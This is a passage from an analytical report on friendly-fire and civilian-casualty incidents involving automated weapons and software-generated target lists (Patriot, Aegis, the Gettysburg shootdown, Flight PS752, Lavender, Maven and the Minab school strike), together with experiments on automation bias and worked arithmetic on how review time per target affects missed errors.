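Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. The Navy's Aegis system gives a captain more settings between manual and automatic. Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), describes how crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for which kinds of track Aegis may engage by itself. An Aegis cruiser also brings together many more people and sources of information than a Patriot control van, which has two soldiers. The Army tried to copy this in the 2006 test with a larger battalion command post, but the crews were poorly trained, so the test was a weak trial of the idea.

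The Navy's record is inconclusive. The Vincennes had a fully staffed control room, but its crew misreported what Aegis had correctly recorded. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own jets, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship had operated with its group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). To compare the two services fairly, we would need to know how many friendly aircraft each had tracked and let pass.

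### A gun with two vetoes

C-RAM, a base-defence gun, fires only if the target is outside its automatic no-fire sector around friendly aircraft and the operator approves the shot. If the operator does nothing, C-RAM does not fire, whereas Patriot in automatic mode launches a missile.

The second veto adds less protection if both vetoes tend to fail on the same aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that the automatic sector fails to protect one friendly aircraft in 100 and the operator alone would miss one in ten. If these failures are independent, one aircraft in 1,000 remains at risk. If the software and the operator both rely on the same transponder reply, the risk stays close to one in 100, and a helicopter with a dead transponder would be no safer than the Tornado.

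Having two vetoes instead of one also raises the chance of wrongly holding fire. A base can usually survive one mortar round that C-RAM should have stopped. Patriot crews in 2003 were expecting missiles with chemical warheads, so the same mistake could have been far worse.

The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for aircraft returning through Patriot's coverage, similar to C-RAM's sector. In 2003 planners had written the Tornado's return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were. A fixed corridor could protect an aircraft whose transponder had failed, because the protection depends on the aircraft's position. But an enemy who discovered the corridor could send a missile down it, so planners would have to keep moving it and tell every battery each time. A battery waiting for its communications equipment might not get the message.

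## Flight PS752 in 2020 and the USS Gettysburg in 2024

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado never received the aircraft's route home. In two later cases, somebody on the same side as the shooters knew what the aircraft were. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, a military office had the airliner's flight plan about twenty minutes before the launch. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two jets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier it was protecting.

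The main sources on Flight PS752 are the final report of Iran's accident investigators, published in March 2021, and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a team of officials who also used classified intelligence. Neither government was neutral, since Iran had fired the missiles and denied it for three days, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Iran controlled the witnesses, the wreckage and the launcher's recordings, so almost everything known about events inside the launcher comes from Iran. Its investigators treated the military's actions as outside their scope. Ukraine called the Iranian report a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth, according to BBC News' *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*.

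### What the launcher's operator saw

At about 2 a.m. that day, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American forces used. It expected an American counterattack, which never came, and had positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran. Brigadier General Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, later said that the air-defence network had several times detected incoming cruise missiles and warned every unit to watch for them.

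The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and missiles that reach 12 to 16 kilometres. Its radar measures an object's position and movement, and software displays the object as a target if it meets set criteria. Military experts told the Government of Canada's team that the operator's screen typically shows only an icon, and that a Tor cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile by itself. The operator had to make that judgment, and the rules also required a second person, at a coordination centre, to approve firing.

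The Tor's direction system was misaligned by 105 degrees, so its display was rotated but otherwise correct. Flight PS752 had taken off from Imam Khomeini airport, southeast of the launcher, but seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator could not have noticed the error from one track, because everything on the display was rotated by the same angle.

The misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. As on the Vincennes, the climb was probably the best evidence on the screen that this was an airliner, although the Canadian team could not establish how precisely this Tor measured height. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment often uses a different radio band from civil transponders and may get no reply from them. Some Tors have a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing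 lights in the dark. Iran has not disclosed whether the operator had IFF equipment or a camera, or tried to use either.

| Tehran time | Event, mostly as Iran reported it |
|---|---|
| 05:54 | The request to clear the flight reaches a joint civil and military office |
| 05:55 | Controllers clear the flight to start its engines |
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The Tor's operator begins analysing the target and classes it as a threat |
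| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report the target, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires |
| 06:14:56 | The first missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires again |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's timeline gives 43 seconds between the start of the analysis and the first launch, and 20 seconds between the failed message and that launch. That is still very little time, but enough for a short question and answer on a working line.

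The rules also barred the operator from firing without approval if the line did not work. By Iran's account, he had to break a rule to launch, unlike a Patriot crew in automatic mode. The Government of Canada's team found nothing to contradict that. It also obtained unconfirmed information that he may have trained others on the Tor, which would make inexperience a poor explanation. Fear is a better one, since attackers usually target such launchers first and a crew that waits for permission may be killed.

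Thirteen seconds after the first missile exploded, with the target still flying and still no answer from his superiors, he fired again.

### What the controllers knew

Iran's only safeguard for flights leaving Tehran that night was to require military approval before each departure. Iran says this was meant to ensure that the defence network recognised civil aircraft. The airport sent the request for Flight PS752 to the Civil-Military Operational Coordination Center, a military-run office inside the civil control centre. Iran says this office also received civil radar data on the flight.

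The safeguard could work only if the office passed what it knew to the launcher operators or their commanders. The Canadian team could find no information on whether it did. The team argues that the flight details should have let both the operator and his command identify the airliner.

That seems right for the command, but less clear for the operator. Suppose someone had told him that an airliner would leave the airport at 06:12. He would have looked to the southeast, found no airliner on his screen there, and then seen an unexplained target apparently coming from Iraq. The message could easily have made that target look more suspicious, because he wouldn't have known that the target was the airliner. A message about the track itself would have helped him more, such as "we have nothing southwest of you" from a command post with a correctly aligned radar. The airliner's height and speed would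 also have helped, because he could have matched them to the target despite the misalignment.

Iran could also have closed the airspace, which would have spared the operator the problem. At about 05:15, controllers stopped using four air routes near the Iraqi border. Iran explained that an American attack there would leave too little time to redirect flights, but it rated the risk to flights leaving Tehran as "low". The Government of Canada's team objects that an attack on Tehran would have been just as hard to predict. This objection is convincing, especially because Iran had put launchers on high alert under the airport's flight paths.

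One outside cue did describe the danger accurately. At 03:40, two and a half hours before Flight PS752 took off, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned American airlines from Tehran's airspace because of the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification". But Ukraine was not on the notice's distribution list.

### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Both governments accept that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, and Canada found no evidence that anyone ordered the attack. They disagree about how many other people could have caught the error and how long they had to do so.

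Iran says the crew moved the Tor 100 metres at 04:54, which caused the misalignment, and then left it on standby until 06:07. The previous departure was at 05:39, so on this account Flight PS752 was the first airliner that the misaligned launcher detected leaving the airport, and nobody had a chance to notice the error earlier.

The Canadian team doubts most of this. A Tor would probably drive such a short distance under its own power, and it does not normally need realigning afterwards. Standby usually means the radar is off, which makes little sense for a unit on the highest alert. The team thinks the Tor was probably operating for about six hours. A crew that shuts down a Tor to carry it on a trailer has to realign it on arrival. That might explain the error, but the team could not confirm that the Tor was moved this way.

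Nine flights left the airport before PS752 that morning, four of them after 04:54. If the Tor picked them up, each would have appeared in the wrong place. The operator should have asked his command about them, and the command should have noticed that his directions didn't match its own. The Government of Canada concludes that the command very likely missed many chances to correct the Tor or take its operator off duty.

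The argument about standby is strong, but the earlier flights also raise a problem for the Canadian version. If the operator had asked about four similar tracks and been told each time that it was an airliner, it is hard to see why the fifth frightened him. Perhaps he never asked, or the line was already failing, or the misalignment happened later than Canada supposes. In Iran's version he had seen no departures, so this problem does not arise. But that version also clears his commanders of having missed anything, which is a reason to want the recordings before believing it.

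The two sides also differ on the failed message. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had cut the operator off. Canada found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack and thought overload more plausible, but could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. The coordination centre has no recording of a message. An overload would have been partly predictable, because on a night when every unit is looking for cruise missiles, many operators will need the same advice at once. The line is therefore most likely to fail when the most people depend on it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, knew that its communications equipment had not arrived.

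### The Gettysburg's picture of the sky

The Gettysburg was the air-defence command ship in the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, so crews on the other ships relied on the Gettysburg's crew to judge what was in the air. On 21 December 2024 the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis fired back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

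That night the cruiser fired two missiles at returning F/A-18 Super Hornets. One destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation report a year later.

The Gettysburg carried Aegis, the same combat system as the Vincennes. Its operators could normally recognise a friendly jet directly through either IFF or Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. UTC. That outage ended more than two hours before the cruiser fired at 11:25 p.m., but the link had been unreliable for weeks. The investigators also listed a fault in the messages aircraft use to report their own positions.

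The IFF fault did more damage because the people using the system did not know about it. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the equipment sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to show replies in a newer military code or failed to connect them with tracks shared between ships. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over in the control room while the jets were returning, and that nobody told them about the fault. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was also having trouble.

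The two jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and mistook the jets for cruise missiles like the ones fired earlier. The captain decided to shoot. Aegis's failure to show that the jets were friendly was serious, but the published findings attribute the shots to the captain's decision and do not describe Aegis as firing automatically.

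An invented example shows how much it matters to know that IFF is broken. Suppose one in five unidentified tracks approaching the ships is a missile and the rest are friendly jets, so the odds of a missile are 1 to 4. Missiles never answer IFF. If the equipment works, friendly jets fail to answer only 2% of the time, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. Silence then raises the odds of a missile to 12.5 to 1, or about 93%. If the equipment is faulty and misses 80% of friendly replies, silence is only 1.25 times as likely from a missile, and the probability is about 24%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who hasn't heard about the fault will be confident that a silent track is a missile, which would normally be reasonable. An operator who has heard about it should hesitate.

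The belief that all the jets had landed was even worse. An operator who thought no friendly aircraft were in the air would have no reason to check whether an unknown track was one.

### Evidence that the jets were friendly

The returning jets should have been recognisable despite these faults. The investigators found "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft, according to The Washington Times. The jets were on their way to land on the Truman, and one had just refuelled the other in the air. The carrier's flight controllers had good reason to know that aircraft were still out, so the cruiser's crew could have corrected their count by calling to ask how many had not yet landed.

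Another Aegis ship might have been less help than the carrier, whose count of its own aircraft depended on neither IFF nor Aegis. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. If another Aegis ship had agreed with the cruiser, its report could have been misleading, as the second Patriot battery's was in 2003.

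The control room was also poorly placed to use what the rest of the group knew. The Gettysburg had rejoined the Truman only three or four days earlier and took no part in planning that day's strikes. The air wing's defence briefing did not reach every unit. During the evening, commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged.

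The investigators concluded that shooting was wrong given "the totality of information available" to the captain. They also wrote that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. These findings are consistent only if "available" includes information elsewhere in the ship or group that he could have asked for. A commander who doesn't ask deserves blame, but for a different failure than ignoring good evidence he has seen.

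### "Stop shooting at us"

The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed that what others had identified as a cruise missile had blue tracks, the colour for friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for reporting possible friendly fire. News of a possible mistake spread, but the battle watch captain, who appears to have been on the strike group's staff rather than the cruiser's, gave no order to hold fire or break off for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports.

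This delay is alarming, but it probably did not cause the loss of the jet, because the radio call came only after the cruiser had started shooting. The crew of the first jet had watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. An immediate order might have stopped the second launch, about a minute after the first, if the cruiser had received it in time. After that, the remaining four minutes mattered mainly to a third Super Hornet, which the cruiser had targeted but did not fire on. Earlier information about the IFF fault or the missing jets could have saved the first jet.

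The call was as trustworthy as an outside cue can be, since an enemy would have had to get onto the Navy's own circuit to fake it. But its four words didn't identify the ship that was firing or the aircraft under attack. The War Zone reports confusion about what the Gettysburg was shooting at, and says that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. As with the Tor near Tehran, someone had to match a true statement to a particular track. An order for every ship to hold fire would have avoided that step. It would have briefly exposed the ships if Houthi missiles were still coming, but a minute of exposure was surely better than continuing to shoot at their own pilots.

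### Whether anyone objected

The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". It does not define forceful backup, but in the Navy, backup usually means speaking up about a mistake, even to a superior, and forceful backup means pressing until someone responds. The sailor on the Vincennes who called out "possible COMAIR" gave backup, but not forcefully enough to change the decision.

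The published accounts do not identify anyone aboard the Gettysburg who questioned the targets before the first launch. The only recorded concern came from the captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors about the decision to switch strike jets to air defence. He was right to worry about having more friendly jets around the ships during an attack, but his call did not establish which ones were still flying when he fired.

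A lack of forceful backup could mean that somebody had doubts and kept quiet, or that nobody had doubts. Training sailors to speak up would help in the first case, but it would do little for a watch that believed IFF was working and every jet had landed, because they had no obvious reason to object. The known facts about the Gettysburg suggest that missing information was at least as important as silence. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, said that he himself had failed to add up the risks from the group's faulty equipment and limited practice, and that adding them up would have prompted "a questioning attitude and more effective backup".

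### The four conditions, and how sure each crew had to be

The table applies the four conditions to each piece of information that could have changed a decision.

| Outside cue | Did it reach the person? | Was it in time? | Was it believed? | Could the person act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS752's clearance and flight plan | No evidence that it reached the operator | Available about 20 minutes before launch | Never tested | Yes, by holding fire |
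| Command's view of the Tor's target | No, the operator's message failed | 20 seconds remained | Never tested | Yes, by holding fire |
| The Gettysburg's IFF fault | Not passed to the new watch | Known well beforehand | Never tested | Yes, by checking another way |
| Jets still waiting to land | The cruiser's crew believed the opposite | Available before launch | Never tested | Yes, by holding fire |
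| "Stop shooting at us" | Yes, at least to the group's staff | Too late for the first jet | Unclear | Yes, but no order for almost five minutes |

Most of these cues never reached the person about to fire, so neither case is much evidence of whether that person would have believed them over the screen. The Gettysburg's radio call is the exception, but even there the delay could have come from confusion rather than disbelief.

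The crews also faced very different potential harms, so the earlier rule, which weighs the harm from a wrong shot against the harm from wrongly holding fire, sets them different thresholds. If harm is measured roughly by deaths, a Tor operator protecting a crew of four from a target that might be an airliner with 176 people aboard would need to be about 98% sure the target was hostile before firing (176 ÷ 180). If a missile would kill 37 people, as in the attack on the Stark, he would still need to be about 83% sure.

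A Super Hornet carries two people. If a missile that the Gettysburg's captain let pass would certainly hit a ship and kill 37, firing would be justified once the chance that the contact was a missile exceeded about 5%. That low threshold seems to excuse him almost completely. But if the group still had a nine-in-ten chance of stopping the missile after he held fire for a few seconds, the expected deaths from waiting would fall to 3.7 and the threshold would rise to about 35%. Waiting would also have given him time to ask the carrier about its jets. A captain under missile attack cannot be expected to hold fire until he is certain, so the case against his decision rests mainly on how easily he could have found out what the contact was.

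### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly to a Kuwaiti pilot. If so, a person chose to fire at each jet, and a supervisor had no automated weapon to stop. The losses would still be relevant if the pilot's radar or IFF had wrongly marked the jets as hostile while a controller on the ground knew they were American.

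## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

People who approve a list of targets usually don't face the deadline of an air-defence crew, which has seconds or minutes to decide because something is flying towards it. The computation behind the list can run for hours or days over stored data, such as phone records, old satellite photographs and intelligence files. A person still has to approve each strike, and someone who learns that a building is now a school could correct the list years before anyone fires.

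The two best-known cases are Israel's alleged use of the Lavender system in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026. During the Iran campaign, a missile strike killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab.

### How software makes a list

Software can learn what known members of an armed group have in common, perhaps whom they call or how often they change phones, and then score everyone else by how closely they resemble those members. Officers choose a cut-off score, and everyone above it goes on the list. Lowering the cut-off makes the list longer and usually less accurate, because the people added resemble known members less.

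Software that ranks places can start from a database that lists each site's coordinates, a label such as "naval base" and the date of its last review. It adds newer data, ranks the sites by their importance to the campaign and suggests weapons. The main American system for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

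A reviewer who sees only a name with a score, or a labeled point on a map, is in the same position as a Patriot operator looking at a track the system has labeled hostile. The reviewer can't tell from the label "naval base" whether an analyst last checked it a week ago or ten years ago.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers alleged that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

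According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then let staff adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for each choice. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because the groups' fighters were men.

The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

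The two accounts agree that a computer tool combined intelligence on suspected militants and that a person had to approve the result. They disagree about whether the output was a target list and how much checking followed. Outsiders would need the army's sample and its review records to settle this. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) presents review times of "mere seconds" in Gaza as fact, but the best-known evidence for them is still testimony from unnamed officers.

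### What twenty seconds could catch

If the alleged 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, fewer than one in 500 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents. Software can correctly clear more than 99% of a population and still list thousands of people by mistake.

Checking the target's sex would catch these errors only when the person wrongly listed was a woman. If half of those wrongly listed were women, the check would remove 1,850 names, and 5.3% of the remaining names would be wrong. But Abraham's sources said those wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If nine in ten of those wrongly listed were men, the check would remove only 370 names, and 9.1% of the remaining names would still be wrong.

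The outside cue in these cases was local knowledge, such as a man's job or who was now using the phone. A neighbour would know this, but an intelligence officer can't ask the neighbours. The officer could perhaps listen to recent calls or check whether the phone spent its days at an ambulance station, but that would take far longer than 20 seconds. According to the sources, nobody had to make such checks before approving a name.

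The reviewers could have had time to check each name more carefully. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in under five weeks. If the reviews were as short as alleged, someone chose to make them short, although a hundred analysts is a lot for an intelligence service at war, and some names would need checking again as people moved or changed phones.

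A longer review would also wrongly remove some real militants from the list. By the rule used earlier for air defence, a 90% chance that the target is a militant justifies a strike only if striking a non-militant does less than nine times the harm of sparing a militant. That ratio leaves out harm to anyone else in the building, and Abraham's sources alleged that the army often bombed suspects at home, where a strike on the right man could also kill his family.

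### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran it, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. The pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staff can prepare a list long before a war.

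Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven also ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the two together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This figure is close to the number of targets struck, but the software may not have proposed every target struck.

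The best account of how target preparation changed is a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. According to the summary in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, preparing target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. These reports give no review time per target to compare with the 20 seconds alleged in Gaza.

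### The school in Minab

The school's building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound. Its change of use had been visible in satellite images for years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building inside the military compound |
| 2016–2017 | Images show a fence or wall around it and a separate entrance |
| 2018 | Images show a football pitch, painted walls and play markings |
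| 2019 | An American analyst records changes at the site in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| Later years | Analysts review the building again, but nobody updates the main database |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds |

Most of this chronology comes from Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children.

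The Pentagon began a formal investigation in March. It had still not released the report in mid-October 2026, when officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public knowledge of the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials, mostly through The New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg. Dozens of articles repeat these accounts without confirming them independently. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) does provide some separate confirmation, quoting an American official and another source who supported The New York Times' first report of outdated data.

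| Claim | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and the military's preliminary inquiry reportedly agreed | The administration first blamed Iran but has not disputed responsibility since |
| The target data were out of date | Unnamed officials, reported by several news organisations | The Pentagon says the investigation continues |
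| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources, reported by CNN | Officials neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials, reported by Bloomberg | Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself | None published | |
| The strike was a war crime | A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe so | The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work |

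The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, when the football pitch and painted walls had already been visible for a year. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse, or it may have shown the school without anyone recognising it. In that last case, newer photographs alone would not have helped, because someone would also have needed time to examine them properly.

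### Who had the task of looking

In Minab, the outside cue was the building's changed use, which could be found in at least three ways: an analyst had recorded it, commercial satellites had photographed it, and the school operated openly. The information was available seven years before the strike, so it easily met the timing condition, but it never reached the people who approved the target.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the analysts who maintained the main database updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones for later. Central Command also had a team whose job included mapping civilians near possible targets, but the administration had cut it from ten people to one, though it later restored a few posts. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the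 strike.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, each side would have assumed that the other was responsible for checking the intelligence.

CNN's reporting suggests a different failure, in which people overrode correct software warnings. Another Pentagon program, used to develop targets, carried warnings that records were out of date and needed checking. According to CNN, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. If so, the case is unusual in this report because the human override made a strike more likely.

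Bloomberg's sources describe staff who thought the software would detect old data, while CNN's describe commanders who had been told the data was old and went ahead. Different people could have made each mistake, and the two mistakes need different remedies. Training staff to distrust Maven might fix the first, but it would not stop a commander who has read the warning and wants to strike the target anyway.

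The commanders have a partial defence. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so the warning probably appeared on many records, most of which may still have been correct. A warning that a record is old only slightly raises the chance that it is wrong. The analyst's note was about this site and would have been far stronger evidence. But the general warning should still have prompted someone to look at a recent photograph, which is a small burden compared with the harm of destroying the wrong building. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike cannot be called a "blameless mistake" because the military has a duty to take all feasible precautions.

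### How much AI contributed

Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, and they seem to be right about the choice of this building. The database had labelled it as military for years, so planners using paper maps made from the same database could have chosen it too. Semafor notes that human reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

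AI could still have contributed by reducing how much Central Command's staff checked. If Maven let them assemble a far longer list before the war, the list was more likely to include fixed sites with old records, and the staff had less time to check each site. Trust in the software may also have discouraged them from checking, an example of the automation bias that later experiments examine. Bloomberg's sources support both suggestions, but nobody has shown that the staff would have checked this site if they had prepared the list by hand.

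### Total review time and time per target

Each target can get less attention than before even if machine assistance frees staff from routine work and leaves more hours for review, as its supporters often say.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a target's record takes one minute, comparing old and new photographs takes ten, and asking the analyst who covers the region takes thirty. Suppose also that 5% of targets are wrong, and that only the photographs or the analyst would reveal the errors.

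| | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets on the list | 20 | 1,000 |
| Total review time | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| Review time per target | 45 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Checks that fit in that time | All three | Reading the record |
| Wrong targets on the list | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong targets that reviewers miss | 0 | 50 |

The reviewers work twice as long but miss fifty errors, up from none. They would need 750 hours to spend 45 minutes on every target on the longer list.

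In general, let *N* be the number of targets, *e* the share that are wrong and *T* the total time spent on review, divided equally. Let *c*(*t*) be the chance that a review lasting *t* minutes exposes an error. The expected number of wrong targets that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*(*T* ÷ *N*)).

Extra review hours help only if they raise *T* ÷ *N*, the time per target. If the list grows faster than the hours, each review gets shorter. Even if the hours grow as fast as the list, reviewers miss more errors, because reviews of the same quality miss the same share of a larger number of errors. Hehir writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour. At that rate, giving each target a 45-minute review would take 750 people working at once.

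### Using the machine to check

Defenders of these systems could be right under this formula. Software that puts the old and new photographs side by side makes each minute of review more useful, so *c*(*t*) rises even if *t* does not. If software can also pick out the doubtful targets, reviewers can spend more of their time on those instead of dividing it equally.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites have changed use since their last review. Software compares photographs and flags 80% of the changed sites and 10% of the unchanged ones, leaving reviewers 114 sites to examine. At 45 minutes per site, that takes about 86 hours. Ten reviewers working ten-hour days could finish within a day, while one would need nearly nine days. The software would miss four of the changed sites, while a one-minute check of every record would miss all 20.

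After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that the technology that speeds up targeting should also strengthen oversight, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments to leave to humans.

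Palantir would have to measure how well such a filter works. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old, and spotting a new wall is a different task from recognising a vehicle. But if the filter caught only 60% of changed sites, it would miss eight of the twenty. It would also need access to the system where the analyst left the 2019 note, and commanders would have to give reviewers time to examine what it flagged.

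## Experiments on operators who hold evidence against the machine

Most of the operators in the incidents so far never received the information that could have corrected them, so we don't know whether they would have believed it over the machine. Experiments can test this by giving people good evidence that a machine is wrong and counting how often they act on it.

The experiments count two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. A commission error is a missed override, in which the operator obeys the machine even though the available evidence shows that it is wrong.

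### Perfect gauges and an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known test, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid sometimes wasn't.

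Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also obeyed 65% of its wrong directives, even though the evidence against each directive was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
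|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures in its column from the total.)

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The article's abstract reports the opposite, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented, which could easily be the case with a weapon.

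The students estimated on average that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so their obedience can't be explained by a belief that the aid was nearly perfect. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. People can leave monitoring to a machine even when they have a fairly low opinion of it.

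### A false engine fire

Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots normally flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During a simulated flight, the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

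The pilots' own answers count against defending the shutdown as a precaution, and checking the other indicators would have taken very little time. The argument for precaution is that an airliner can usually fly with one engine off, while an engine fire can be fatal.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember expected signs that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about testimony after a shootdown. A few operators on the Vincennes recalled seeing a military code for the airliner, and some of those memories could be false in the same way. The reports of a descent are different because the coordinator made them before the launch.

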